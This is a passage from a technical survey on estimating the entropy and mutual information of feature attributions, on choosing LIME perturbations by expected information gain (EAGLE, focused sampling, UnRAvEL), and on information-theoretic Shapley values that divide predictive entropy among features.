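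The joint entropy of $d$ attributions is computed from the determinant of their covariance matrix. With $M$ draws, the deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so they span at most $M-1$ dimensions. If $M \le d$, the estimated determinant is therefore zero and the estimated entropy is minus infinity, whatever the true covariance. When $M$ is just above $d$, the estimate is finite but nearly useless. For nine attributions and ten draws, the bias is −5.1 nats and the standard deviation is 1.6 nats. For 20 attributions and 100 draws, the bias is −1.1 nats and the standard deviation is 0.34 nats.

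For Gaussian data, the bias depends only on $d$ and $M$, so the analyst can subtract it exactly. The estimate's variance shrinks to zero only if $M$ grows faster than $d$. Cai and colleagues prove that this holds even if the attributions are known to be independent with one common variance, because the log-determinant multiplies any error in the logarithm of that common variance by $d$.

The Gaussian formula also gives the wrong entropy for non-Gaussian posteriors, no matter how many draws there are. For the earlier posterior with narrow peaks at −0.3 and 0.3, it gives 0.23 nats, while the true entropy is −0.88.

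A histogram assumes nothing about the density's shape except that it is constant within each bin. The analyst computes the plug-in entropy of the bins and adds the logarithm of the bin width. Narrow bins hold too few draws, which biases the estimate downward, while wide bins blur the density, which biases it upward. For a Gaussian posterior with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 100 draws, bins of 0.01 give a bias of about −0.15 nats. With bins of 0.05, the bias from having few draws is only −0.03 nats and blurring adds about 0.04, so the two nearly cancel. The best width depends on the posterior, which the analyst doesn't know.

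Nearest-neighbour estimators let the draws choose the resolution. Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed the basic version in 1987. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance from draw $i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the density there is roughly $k/M$ divided by the volume of a ball with that radius. Averaging minus the logarithm of this density, with a small correction, gives

$$\hat h = \psi(M)-\psi(k)+\ln c_d+\frac{d}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ln \varepsilon_i,$$

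where $c_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating mutual information*, extended the idea to two variables. Their method, usually called KSG, finds the distance to the $k$-th neighbour in the joint space, then counts how many draws lie within that distance in each variable separately. Using the same distance for all three entropies makes much of their error cancel.

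Both methods assume that the density hardly changes between neighbouring draws, which attributions can violate. If LIME sets a coefficient to exactly zero in several draws, the distance between them is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If the attributions for glucose and BMI must add up to a known total, their draws lie on a line. The formula still uses the area of a disc, so the estimated joint entropy falls by about 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in draws and does not converge. As before, the remedy is to drop one of the two attributions.

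Neural estimators train a network on the draws. MINE, a widely used example, looks for a function $f$ that makes the right side of

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[f(x,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big]$$

as large as possible. The first average is over real pairs and the second over pairs matched at random. InfoNCE instead trains a network to pick the real partner out of a set of candidates, and its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. They compare how well a network can reconstruct one variable with and without access to the other. All of these methods assume that the network can represent the relationship and that it won't simply memorise the sample.

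That second assumption is a serious one when there are few draws. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested the main families of estimators on synthetic data with known mutual information in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*. On pairs of single numbers, MINE's average error was 1.9 to 2.5 nats with 100 samples, depending on network size, and about 1.4 to 1.5 with 10,000. InfoNCE's error fell from about 3 nats to 1.1. No family was best in every setting, but nearest-neighbour methods did best on small samples in few dimensions and needed the least computation. Diffusion methods did best with many dimensions and high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

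Foresti and colleagues also passed simple data through an invertible transformation, which leaves the mutual information unchanged, and found that every estimator became less accurate. Mutual information is attractive partly because it is invariant to units and scales, but estimates of it lack this invariance.

Diffusion methods also need different settings for different problems. *MMG* (2025) found that its more stable version was better when the mutual information was low, but underestimated values of 10 to 15 nats. A noisier version with less bias did better at those higher values, though the analyst would have to know roughly how large the mutual information was to choose between them.

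Another recent approach is to train a neural network as the estimator. In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained one on 625,000 synthetic data sets labelled with their true mutual information, so that it could estimate the mutual information of a new sample directly. They tested it on samples of 10 to 500 points, with up to 32 dimensions and true mutual information of up to 40 nats. On samples of 10 to 100 points, its root-mean-square error was 1.8 nats for distribution families seen in training and 2.8 nats for unseen ones, compared with 5.5 and 6.1 nats for KSG.

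MIST is a clear improvement, but an error of 2.8 nats is larger than most of the mutual information values in the examples above. With 300 to 500 samples, the error fell to 0.5 nats on distribution families seen in training but stayed near 3 on unseen ones. A second version of MIST also predicts intervals, which were almost perfectly calibrated on seen families and more reliable than bootstrap intervals around KSG. There is no proof that MIST's estimates converge to the true value, and posterior draws of attributions might not resemble any of the distributions in its training set.

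### The logarithmic limit

An alternative to estimating the mutual information itself is to find a guaranteed lower bound, a number that the mutual information almost certainly exceeds. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves that such a bound can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size. Suppose a method takes $M$ samples ($N$ in the paper) and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. If $M$ is at least 50, then on any distribution the method returns at most $2\ln M+5$ nats with a probability of at least 96%.

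The proof constructs a second distribution that looks the same but contains much less information. It is easiest to follow for relative entropy. Suppose we know $p$ exactly and have $M$ samples from $q$, and want a lower bound on $D(p\,\|\,q)$. Replace $q$ with

$$\tilde q = \left(1-\tfrac1M\right)q+\tfrac1M\,p.$$

Since $\tilde q$ is at least $p/M$ everywhere, $D(p\,\|\,\tilde q)$ is at most $\ln M$. But with probability at least one quarter, none of the $M$ samples from $\tilde q$ comes from the $p$ component, in which case they look exactly like samples from $q$. A method that often returned more than $\ln M$ on samples from $q$ would therefore exceed the true value too often on samples from $\tilde q$. For entropy, McAllester and Stratos instead replace the rare outcomes of a distribution with a limited number of equally likely ones. A sample is unlikely to contain any of these twice,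 so millions of rare outcomes can't be distinguished from infinitely many. The result for mutual information follows because the mutual information of discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, and binning extends this to continuous variables.

For 100 samples, $2\ln M+5$ is 14.2 nats, so the theorem doesn't rule out estimates of one or two nats. It matters when the true value is large, as it is for a precise explainer. With a model spread of 0.05 and sampling noise of 0.000005, the mutual information between the attribution and the parameters is 9.2 nats. Foresti and colleagues argue that estimators without assumptions need at least about $e^{I}$ samples, which is 10,000 here, and their own estimates levelled off at high values. The same problem applies to the RATE scores. One earlier example had a divergence of 20.5 nats, and certifying it from samples alone would take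 about 800 million of them.

An analyst can avoid this limit by making assumptions about the distribution. RATE needs no such sample because it assumes a Gaussian posterior and computes the divergence from means and covariances. Likewise, if the model spread and the explainer noise are both Gaussian, the analyst can estimate the two variances from a few dozen draws and calculate 9.2 nats from their ratio. This is consistent with the theorem because the analyst accepts that the result is wrong for other distributions. The estimate can still be imprecise because, as Foresti and colleagues note, a tiny error in a correlation near one causes a large error in the mutual information. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999, the mutual information is 6.56 nats, and raising the correlation by one millionth makes it infinite.

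McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies. The average log loss of a fitted model $q$ on data from $p$ is at least the entropy of $p$. This loss can be estimated from $M$ samples with an error that falls like $1/\sqrt M$ if the loss is bounded above. This gives a reliable upper bound on entropy, although a large lower bound is not possible. Fitting one model to $X$ alone and another to $X$ given $Y$ gives upper bounds on $H(X)$ and $H(X \mid Y)$, and subtracting the second from the first gives the estimate.

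In a test with 128-dimensional Gaussian variables and a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, the new method estimated 104.2. MINE gave 34.6 and InfoNCE gave 4.85, which is the natural logarithm of 128, its number of candidates. The test favoured the new method, which used Gaussian or similar logistic models on Gaussian data. Every method received 3,000 fresh batches of 128 samples. Because the new method subtracts one upper bound from another, its estimate is not a bound in either direction. On news articles matched at random, where the true value should be about zero, it returned −2.4 bits.

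Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, avoid the limit by replacing the relative entropy in the definition of mutual information with the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far probability has to move. For attributions, this distance would have the same units as $\phi_j$, and peaks at ±3 would contribute more than peaks at ±0.3. But it can't be interpreted in bits, and it isn't invariant to scale. Ozair and colleagues tested it only for training image models.

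### With 10, 100 or 10,000 draws

The table gives the average error of some of these estimates in cases where the true value is known. For the Gaussian entropy, it also gives the standard deviation. All values are in nats.

| Estimate | 10 draws | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian entropy of one attribution, bias | −0.06 | −0.005 | −0.00005 |
| Gaussian entropy of one attribution, standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.007 |
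| Plug-in entropy of the top feature (ten equally likely), bias | −0.53 | −0.05 | −0.0005 |
| Plug-in mutual information of two independent variables (ten equally likely bins each), bias | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.004 |

These figures assume independent draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common way of sampling from a posterior, produces correlated draws, so 10,000 may be only as informative as a few hundred independent ones. Before calculating anything, the analyst should run the explainer twice on some of the models to see how much of the spread comes from the explainer's own sampling noise. If much of it does, adding perturbations will help more than adding draws. A plot of the draws will show any separate peaks, exact zeros or fixed totals, all of which affect the choice of estimator.

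With 10 draws, it is best to report the mean and standard deviation and omit entropy. If the draws look roughly Gaussian, an interval of 2.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean should contain a further draw 95% of the time. The multiplier is larger than the usual 1.96 because the mean and standard deviation are themselves uncertain. The range from the lowest to the highest draw contains only 82% of the posterior on average. For a discrete question, a raw count such as "glucose came first in 8 of 10 draws" is better than an entropy because readers can see how small the sample was. Ten draws are too few to estimate the joint entropy of more than two or three attributions, or to estimate mutual information from bins.

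With 100 draws, the standard deviation is accurate to about 7%, and the entropy of an attribution's sign, or of which of ten features ranks first, becomes usable with a Miller-Madow or jackknife correction. If the distribution of a single attribution has several peaks, a nearest-neighbour estimate of its entropy is better than the Gaussian formula. The KSG method can estimate the mutual information between two attributions. The analyst should then repeat the calculation several times with one of the two lists shuffled, which destroys any relationship. If the original estimate isn't clearly above the shuffled ones, it is no evidence of a relationship. Variance is still the better choice for dividing uncertainty between the model and the explainer.

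With 10,000 draws, any of the classical estimators has negligible bias for one or two attributions, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give an interval without a Gaussian assumption. Joint entropies of a few dozen attributions are feasible if the posterior is close to Gaussian. A ranking of ten features may still have far too many possible orders for its entropy to be estimated reliably, and the mutual information between a precise explainer's attributions and the parameters may still be too high to estimate. Repeating the estimate with half of the draws is a simple check for bias. If the result changes by more than the random variation between halves, bias remains. Neural estimators become worth considering for relationships between many attributions at once, preferably after reducing the number of dimensions. Foresti and colleagues found that this reduction helped even neural estimators.

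After 10,000 draws, the choice of approximate posterior is likely to matter more than the number of draws. Comparing an ensemble with a Laplace approximation is then a better use of computing than taking another 10,000 draws from either. If their standard deviations differ by a factor of two, the entropies differ by 0.69 nats, about a hundred times the sampling error of a Gaussian entropy estimate from 10,000 draws.

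## Can information gain decide which model queries to make next?

LIME draws its perturbations at random, although some are more informative about the attributions than others. If a model is slow to run or its owner charges per query, choosing the queries may be worthwhile. Bayesian experimental design, which goes back to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley, picks the observation with the highest expected information gain. This gain is the current entropy of the unknown quantity minus its expected entropy after the observation. It equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the observation (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*).

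Chugh, Prasad and Shah apply this idea to perturbations in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same linear surrogate as BayesLIME and queries the model on the perturbations that should most reduce the entropy of the surrogate's coefficients.

### The gain from one query

Suppose the variance $\sigma^2$ of the surrogate's error is known. After the queries so far, the coefficients have a Gaussian posterior with covariance $\sigma^2 V_\phi$. Querying the model on a perturbation $z$ with weight $\pi(z)$ changes $V_\phi$ to $V_\phi^+$, where

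$$(V_\phi^+)^{-1} = V_\phi^{-1} + \pi(z)\,zz^\top.$$

The entropy of a Gaussian is half the log-determinant of its covariance plus a constant, so the gain is $\tfrac12\ln\det V_\phi - \tfrac12\ln\det V_\phi^+$. For any vector $u$ and invertible matrix $A$, $\det(A+uu^\top) = \det(A)\,(1+u^\top A^{-1}u)$. The gain is therefore

$$\tfrac12\ln\!\big(1+\pi(z)\,z^\top V_\phi z\big).$$

This rises with $\pi(z)\,z^\top V_\phi z$, so EAGLE selects the candidates with the largest product. The product is the variance in the surrogate's prediction at $z$ due to uncertainty about the coefficients, $\sigma^2 z^\top V_\phi z$, divided by the variance of the error, $\sigma^2/\pi(z)$. The earlier formula for a noisy explainer, $\tfrac12\ln(1+\tau^2/s^2)$, has the same form.

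Expected information gain does not depend on the units of the coefficients, although differential entropy does. Switching to percentage points adds $\ln 100$ per coefficient to the entropy both before and after the query, so the additions cancel. A non-linear change of scale adds a term that depends on the coefficient's value, but averaged over the possible outputs, that term is also the same before and after. Feng and Marzouk (2019), in *A layered multiple importance sampling scheme for focused optimal Bayesian experimental design*, note that criteria based on the average variance lack this invariance.

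One example has two features and $V_\phi = I$ before any query. The weight appears separately because it can depend on details of the copy that $z$ doesn't record.

| Candidate $z$ | Weight $\pi(z)$ | $\pi(z)\,z^\top V_\phi z$ | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| (1, 1) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| (1, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |

The output at (1, 1) depends on both coefficients, so it is more informative than (1, 0) if its weight is above 0.5. Once EAGLE has queried (1, 1), repeating it would gain only 0.24 nats, while (1, 0) would gain 0.26, so the best choice changes after every query. But EAGLE picks queries in batches, using the same $V_\phi$ for the whole batch. With a batch of two and two copies of (1, 1) available, it would take both copies and gain 0.72 nats, although one copy plus (1, 0) would gain 0.74.

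Expected information gain is an old criterion. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) shows that for linear models with Gaussian errors, maximising it is the same as Bayesian D-optimal design, which minimises the determinant of the posterior covariance. *cvxoptdes* (2026), a software package for designing experiments, uses this equivalence.

### Focused sampling and UnRAvEL

BayesLIME's own method, focused sampling, also starts from a few random perturbations and then draws a pool of candidates. For each candidate, Slack and colleagues compute the variance of the surrogate's prediction,

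$$\big(z^\top V_\phi z + 1\big)\,s^2\,\frac{N}{N-2},$$

and choose candidates at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\text{variance}/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice favours high variances.

This formula omits the candidate's own weight. In the example, leaving out the last factor, the variances are 2, 3 and 3 in units of $s^2$, so focused sampling treats the second and third candidates as equally good, whereas EAGLE ranks the third last. Without a weight, the most distant perturbations tend to look best. *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs* describes the same effect in ordinary regression, where the optimal inputs for learning coefficients lie at the corners of the permitted region. In EAGLE, the kernel limits the distance. For one feature with displacement $z$ from the original input and weight $\exp(-z^2/w^2)$, the product $z^2\exp(-z^2/w^2)$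 is largest at $z = w$, one kernel width away.

Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs. Their score for fit, the density of the surrogate's error at zero, settled within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, compared with more than 1,000 with random sampling. However, this score depends on the errors at the queried perturbations, which differ between the two methods, so the comparison with reference attributions from 10,000 random perturbations is more convincing. Focused sampling came within 0.1 of these attributions (by the sum of absolute differences) after 300 queries, while random sampling needed at least 450. They report an overall speed-up of up to a factor of two.

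UnRAvEL, from Saini and Prasad (2021), in *Select Wisely and Explain*, replaces the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, which can follow a curved function. Its next query is the input $x$ that maximises

$$-\left\|x - x_0 - \frac{\bar\sigma\,\epsilon}{\log n}\right\| + \sigma_n(x).$$

Here $x_0$ is the input to explain, $\bar\sigma$ is the average standard deviation of the features, $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, and $\sigma_n(x)$ is the Gaussian process's posterior standard deviation. The first term keeps queries near $x_0$, with a random offset that shrinks as $n$ grows, and the second favours inputs where the surrogate is uncertain.

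With constant noise, choosing the largest $\sigma_n(x)$ would maximise the expected information gain from one query. The sum of the two terms isn't an information gain, because it adds a distance between inputs to a standard deviation of outputs. Reporting the model's output in percentage points would make the second term 100 times larger and change which inputs are queried. Repeating a query at $x_0$ gives no new information if the model is deterministic, although Saini and Prasad count it as an advantage that the queries eventually coincide with $x_0$.

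### How fast information can accumulate

Chugh and colleagues prove that, if $V_\phi$ starts as the identity, every $z$ has length at most one and no weight exceeds one, then after $t$ queries

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \pi(z_i)\,z_i^\top V_{\phi,i-1}z_i \le 2d\ln\!\left(1+\frac td\right).$$

The proof also shows that the total gain in nats is at most $\tfrac d2\ln(1+t/d)$, which is of order $d\log t$. For 20 features, this limit is 32.6 nats after 500 queries and 39.3 after 1,000, so later queries add much less than early ones. Because the proof does not use EAGLE's selection rule, the same limit holds for random perturbations and is not evidence that EAGLE learns faster.

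A second result gives a number of queries that is enough for accurate coefficients. It assumes that the model's outputs are a linear function with true coefficients $\phi^*$ plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the queries cover every direction. The precise condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of $\sum_i \pi(z_i)z_iz_i^\top$ is at least $\kappa t$ for some $\kappa > 0$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated coefficients are then within a distance $\nu$ of $\phi^*$ once

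$$t \ge \frac1\kappa\left[\frac{(\beta+\|\phi^*\|)^2}{\nu^2}-1\right],\qquad \beta = \sigma\sqrt{d+2\sqrt{d\ln\tfrac1\delta}+2\ln\tfrac1\delta}.$$

The number of queries that the formula requires grows at least as fast as $d^2$, not linearly with $d$ as Chugh and colleagues conclude. They treat $\kappa$ as a constant, but their other assumptions imply that the eigenvalues add up to at most $t$, so the smallest is at most $t/d$ and $\kappa$ is at most $1/d$. With ten features, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\|\phi^*\| = 0.5$ and the best possible $\kappa$, getting within 0.1 of $\phi^*$ with 95% probability takes about 1,030 queries. This result, too, applies to any set of queries that meets the eigenvalue condition, however the software chose them.

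### Experiments

Chugh and colleagues explained random forests on four tabular data sets: COMPAS, German loan applications, incomes from the 1994 US census (Adult) and simulated gamma-ray telescope data (Magic). They also explained neural networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and ImageNet photographs, using 20 patches of each digit and 50 patches of each photograph as features. They explained 50 inputs from each data set. EAGLE started with 10 random perturbations and added batches of 10 from pools of 1,000 candidates, up to 500 queries.

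Stability was the Jaccard similarity between the top five features in repeated runs on the same input, which is the number of features that two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. Two runs that share four of their top five score 4/6, or 0.67. The table omits three of the eight competing methods. Tilia fits a small decision tree instead of a line, and GLIME draws perturbations from a distribution concentrated near the input.

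| Method | COMPAS | German | Adult | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BayesLIME | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| UnRAvEL | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

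EAGLE was the most stable on four of the six data sets. Tilia did better on COMPAS, and GLIME did better on ImageNet. On the tabular data, BayesLIME with focused sampling was no more stable than LIME with random perturbations.

UnRAvEL's low scores contradict its original evaluation. Saini and Prasad used 100 queries and reported the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the similarity. On their three classification data sets, UnRAvEL's distances were 0.15 to 0.30, against 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME. One of these data sets was Adult, so UnRAvEL's similarity there was at least 0.70, compared with 0.28 in the later test. The original evaluation used support vector classifiers and the later test used random forests, which may account for some of the gap. Rankings of explainers by stability evidently don't carry over well from one set-up to another.

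Stability is also weak evidence of accuracy. An explainer that made the same 500 queries on every run would have a perfect stability score of 1.00 for any deterministic model, even if those queries gave misleading coefficients. EAGLE comes closer to repeating its queries than LIME does, because it takes the highest-scoring candidates from each pool instead of a random selection.

Chugh and colleagues measured efficiency with D-efficiency, $(\det V_0/\det V_t)^{1/d}$, where $V_0$ and $V_t$ are the values of $V_\phi$ at the start and after $t$ queries. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to match the D-efficiency that BayesLIME reached with 500, a saving of 22% to 38%. In the data set they highlight, EAGLE's D-efficiency after 500 queries was about 1.5 times that of BayesLIME, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation about 18% smaller. The comparison favours EAGLE because D-efficiency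 is a function of the same determinant that EAGLE is designed to shrink. EAGLE needed even fewer queries on a score for the consistency of signs and ranks across runs, usually matching BayesLIME's 500-query result with 60 to 240.

EAGLE also produced narrower 90% credible intervals. The experiments did not test whether those intervals are well calibrated, although Slack and colleagues ran such a test for BayesLIME. A stronger prior also raised D-efficiency, which shows that a narrow posterior need not come from informative queries.

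Choosing queries also takes time. With 500 queries on COMPAS, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds per explanation, BayesLIME 14.6 and LIME 0.11. In eight seconds, LIME could query the random forest being explained with tens of thousands of random perturbations. EAGLE was faster than BayesLIME and needed fewer queries, but it saves time over LIME only if the queries it avoids would have taken more than the extra eight seconds. If it avoided 100 queries, each would have to take more than about 0.08 seconds, which would be normal for a large network or a remote service but not for a small tabular model.

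### Queries chosen without looking at the outputs

The expression $\tfrac12\ln(1+\pi(z)\,z^\top V_\phi z)$ does not include the model's output. EAGLE refits the surrogate after each batch, but the refit affects the next choice only through $V_\phi$, which depends only on the perturbations and their weights. EAGLE could therefore choose all 500 queries before making the first one. Chugh and colleagues illustrate EAGLE on a toy problem with a curved decision boundary, where its perturbations cover both sides. The rule can't have located that boundary, because it would choose the same perturbations for a model with a different boundary.

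Treating $\sigma^2$ as unknown doesn't change the ranking of single queries because, under the surrogate's assumptions, learning about $\sigma^2$ adds the same expected amount to every candidate's gain. The actual gain, however, depends on the output. With 20 features, an output surprising enough to raise the estimate of $\sigma^2$ by 5% adds 0.49 nats to the entropy, which would cancel the 0.48 nats expected from the best candidate in the table. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) reports that expected and actual gains can differ considerably in physical experiments, and more so when the assumed model is wrong.

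A rule that uses the model's outputs is not necessarily better. US-LIME, another method in the comparison, selects perturbations near the decision boundary, and its stability on the tabular data was only 0.40 to 0.59. EAGLE's surrogate, like BayesSHAP's, treats misfit as noise, so the formula assigns 0.24 nats to an exact repeat of the query at (1, 1), even if the model is deterministic.

### All the coefficients or just one

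EAGLE's gain covers all the coefficients jointly, while a user may care about only one. From the same update of $V_\phi$, the gain about coefficient $j$ alone is

$$-\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1-\frac{\pi(z)\,(V_\phi z)_j^2}{(V_\phi)_{jj}\,\big(1+\pi(z)\,z^\top V_\phi z\big)}\right).$$

If the first feature in the example is glucose, querying (1, 0) gives 0.35 nats of information about its coefficient. Querying (1, 1), with a weight of 0.8, gives only 0.18 nats, although EAGLE ranks it higher. The output at (1, 1) gives information only about the sum of the two coefficients. A lender who wants to know which of two features matters more would learn nothing from EAGLE's first choice, while (1, 0) would give 0.14 nats about the difference between the coefficients.

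Feng and Marzouk give a similar example with an instrument that divides its sensitivity between two unknowns, measuring the first with strength $d$ and the second with strength $1-d$. The best setting for learning about the first unknown alone is $d = 1$. They recommend $d = \tfrac12$ for learning about both, which is right if the noise variance is below 1/8. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, $d = \tfrac12$ gives 3.26 nats in total but only 1.63 about the first unknown, while $d = 1$ gives 2.31 nats, all about the first.

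Bickford Smith and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem when choosing which training examples to label. They prove that for a Gaussian process, the information gained about the model can grow without limit while the information gained about the predictions of interest goes to zero. In their experiments, larger pools of candidates contained more obscure inputs. Maximising the information gained about the parameters favoured those inputs and made the classifier less accurate, sometimes less accurate than one trained on randomly selected examples. They propose maximising the information gained about the predictions of interest instead. To reduce model uncertainty in an attribution, one could likewise choose training examples by their expected information gain about $\phi_j$.

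The problem is milder for EAGLE. Bickford Smith and colleagues note that parameters and predictions are tightly linked in linear models, so learning about one usually helps with the other. Chugh and colleagues also measured the average variance of the coefficients, which would reveal a feature that the joint criterion had neglected. For nearly every input in the tabular data, EAGLE reduced this average more than BayesLIME did. A user interested in one feature could still do better with the formula for a single coefficient, which needs no extra queries.

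### Queries chosen for the wrong surrogate

The expected gain is an average over the outputs that are plausible under the surrogate. MacKay (1992) derived three criteria of this kind in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*. All three assume that the set of hypotheses contains the truth, which MacKay wrote in the abstract "may prove to be their main weakness".

Choosing which queries to make can change the attributions themselves. If the model isn't linear, the best-fitting line depends on how often each perturbation appears in the data. In the earlier diabetes example, where each changed feature halved the weight, LIME's coefficient for glucose converged to 0.333 under random sampling. If EAGLE instead chooses among the same four inputs one at a time, in the long run 32% of its queries go to the original patient, 30% to each copy with one changed feature and 9%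 to the copy with both changed. The coefficient then converges to 0.366, and the credible interval shrinks around that value.

If focused sampling always took the candidate with the highest variance, it would err in the other direction. It would query each input in inverse proportion to its weight, with 44% of the queries going to the most distant copy, which would exactly cancel the kernel. The coefficient would converge to 0.30, the result of a regression with equal weights. The actual method avoids this bias because it chooses at random. As $N$ grows, $z^\top V_\phi z$ goes to zero, all candidates have nearly the same variance, and the selection becomes almost uniform. This fits the results on the bulldog photographs, where focused sampling ended up within about 0.06 of the reference attributions after 1,000 queries. EAGLE always takes the top candidates, however small their advantage,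 so its bias may not fade. Chugh and colleagues did not compare its attributions with a reference from random sampling.

Research on experimental design has confirmed the general problem and suggested remedies. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) points out that a posterior can be biased or unreliable when no parameter value reproduces the true process. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), the expected gain can then favour observations that look informative but aren't. Its method maximises the worst-case gain over a range of departures from the assumed model. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the likelihood with a more robust loss function. In its experiments, this method tended to beat the standard approach when the model was wrong and could match it when the model was right.

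A less demanding precaution for EAGLE would be to set aside some of the queries for random perturbations and fit a second surrogate to those alone. If its coefficients differ from EAGLE's by more than the two sets of intervals can explain, the choice of queries has changed the attribution.

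## How is predictive entropy divided among features, and is that the same as uncertainty about their contributions?

The methods described so far put a distribution on a feature's contribution to a prediction. An uncertainty attribution instead divides the predictive entropy among the features, for example by Shapley values. In the diabetes example, this entropy is 0.325 nats for the reference patient, 0.500 with high BMI alone, 0.611 with high glucose alone and 0.673 with both. High glucose adds 0.286 nats if it is added first and 0.173 if it is added second, so its uncertainty attribution is the average, 0.229 nats. BMI gets 0.119 nats, and the two attributions sum to the full increase of 0.348 nats.

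An uncertainty attribution can be negative for a feature that raises the prediction. If the risk with both features high were 0.90 instead of 0.60, its entropy would be 0.325 nats, the same as for the reference patient. Glucose would then have an attribution of 0.055 nats and BMI −0.055 nats, although both features raise the risk.

Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give an example in which ordinary attributions miss the source of the uncertainty. Two independent features, $X$ and $Z$, are uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is $Y \sim \mathcal N(X, Z^2)$. The expected outcome is $X$, so ordinary Shapley values give all the credit to $X$, although $Z$ alone determines the spread. Given $Z$, the entropy of the outcome is $1.419 + \ln Z$ nats, and $\ln Z$ is −1 on average. If the value function averages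 this entropy over the absent features, $X$ gets zero and $Z$ gets $1 + \ln Z$ nats, which is −1.30 when $Z = 0.1$ and 0.89 when $Z = 0.9$. These attributions don't depend on the unit of $Y$, because they are differences between entropies.

### Four value functions

Watson and colleagues compare four ways to value a coalition $S$ whose features have the values $x_S$. Below, $H(Y \mid x)$ is the entropy of the outcome for one input and $H(Y \mid X)$ is its average over the population.

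| Game | Value of coalition $S$ | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | $-D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y \mid x_S)\big)$ | $D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y)\big)$ |
| Cross entropy | minus the expected log loss of the forecast $p(Y \mid x_S)$ when outcomes follow $p(Y \mid x)$ | $D\big(p(Y \mid x) \parallel p(Y)\big)$ |
| Local entropy | $H(Y \mid x_S)$ | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y)$ |
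| Averaged entropy | average of $H(Y \mid x)$ over the absent features | $H(Y \mid x) - H(Y \mid X)$ |

The KL and cross-entropy games give identical attributions because their value functions differ only by $H(Y \mid x)$, which is the same for every coalition and so cancels out of each feature's marginal contribution. The cross-entropy game averages the log loss over the possible outcomes, so it doesn't need labelled cases, unlike the older LossSHAP, which uses the log loss on the actual outcome.

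The KL game measures how far the features moved the forecast, while the local-entropy game measures how much harder the outcome became to predict. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1 overall, and a single feature raises it to 0.5. The KL game credits the feature with

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9} = 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy, meanwhile, rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so the local-entropy game assigns the feature 0.53 bits of added uncertainty. Both results are correct, because the feature is informative and learning its value makes the two outcomes equally likely. If the feature raised the probability to 0.9 instead, the KL game would assign it 2.54 bits and the entropy game zero.

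The averaged-entropy game also depends on how common the feature is. If the feature is present in 10% of cases, the probability without it must be 0.056 for the overall probability to be 0.1.

| Attribution (bits) | Feature present (10% of cases) | Feature absent (90%) | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Local entropy | 0.53 | −0.16 | −0.09 |
| Averaged entropy | 0.62 | −0.07 | 0 |

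Averaged over the whole population, the KL and local-entropy games both give the mutual information between the feature and the outcome, apart from the sign. Otherwise, they differ only on individual cases. The averaged-entropy game compares each case with the typical case, so its attributions average to zero, and ranking features over a whole data set requires absolute values.

### Conditional independence

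Watson and colleagues prove that, in the KL, cross-entropy and local-entropy games, a feature's contribution to a coalition $S$ is zero for every input if and only if the outcome is independent of that feature given the features in $S$. With ordinary Shapley values, this independence still implies a zero contribution, but the contribution can also be zero without it, as it is for $Z$ in the example above.

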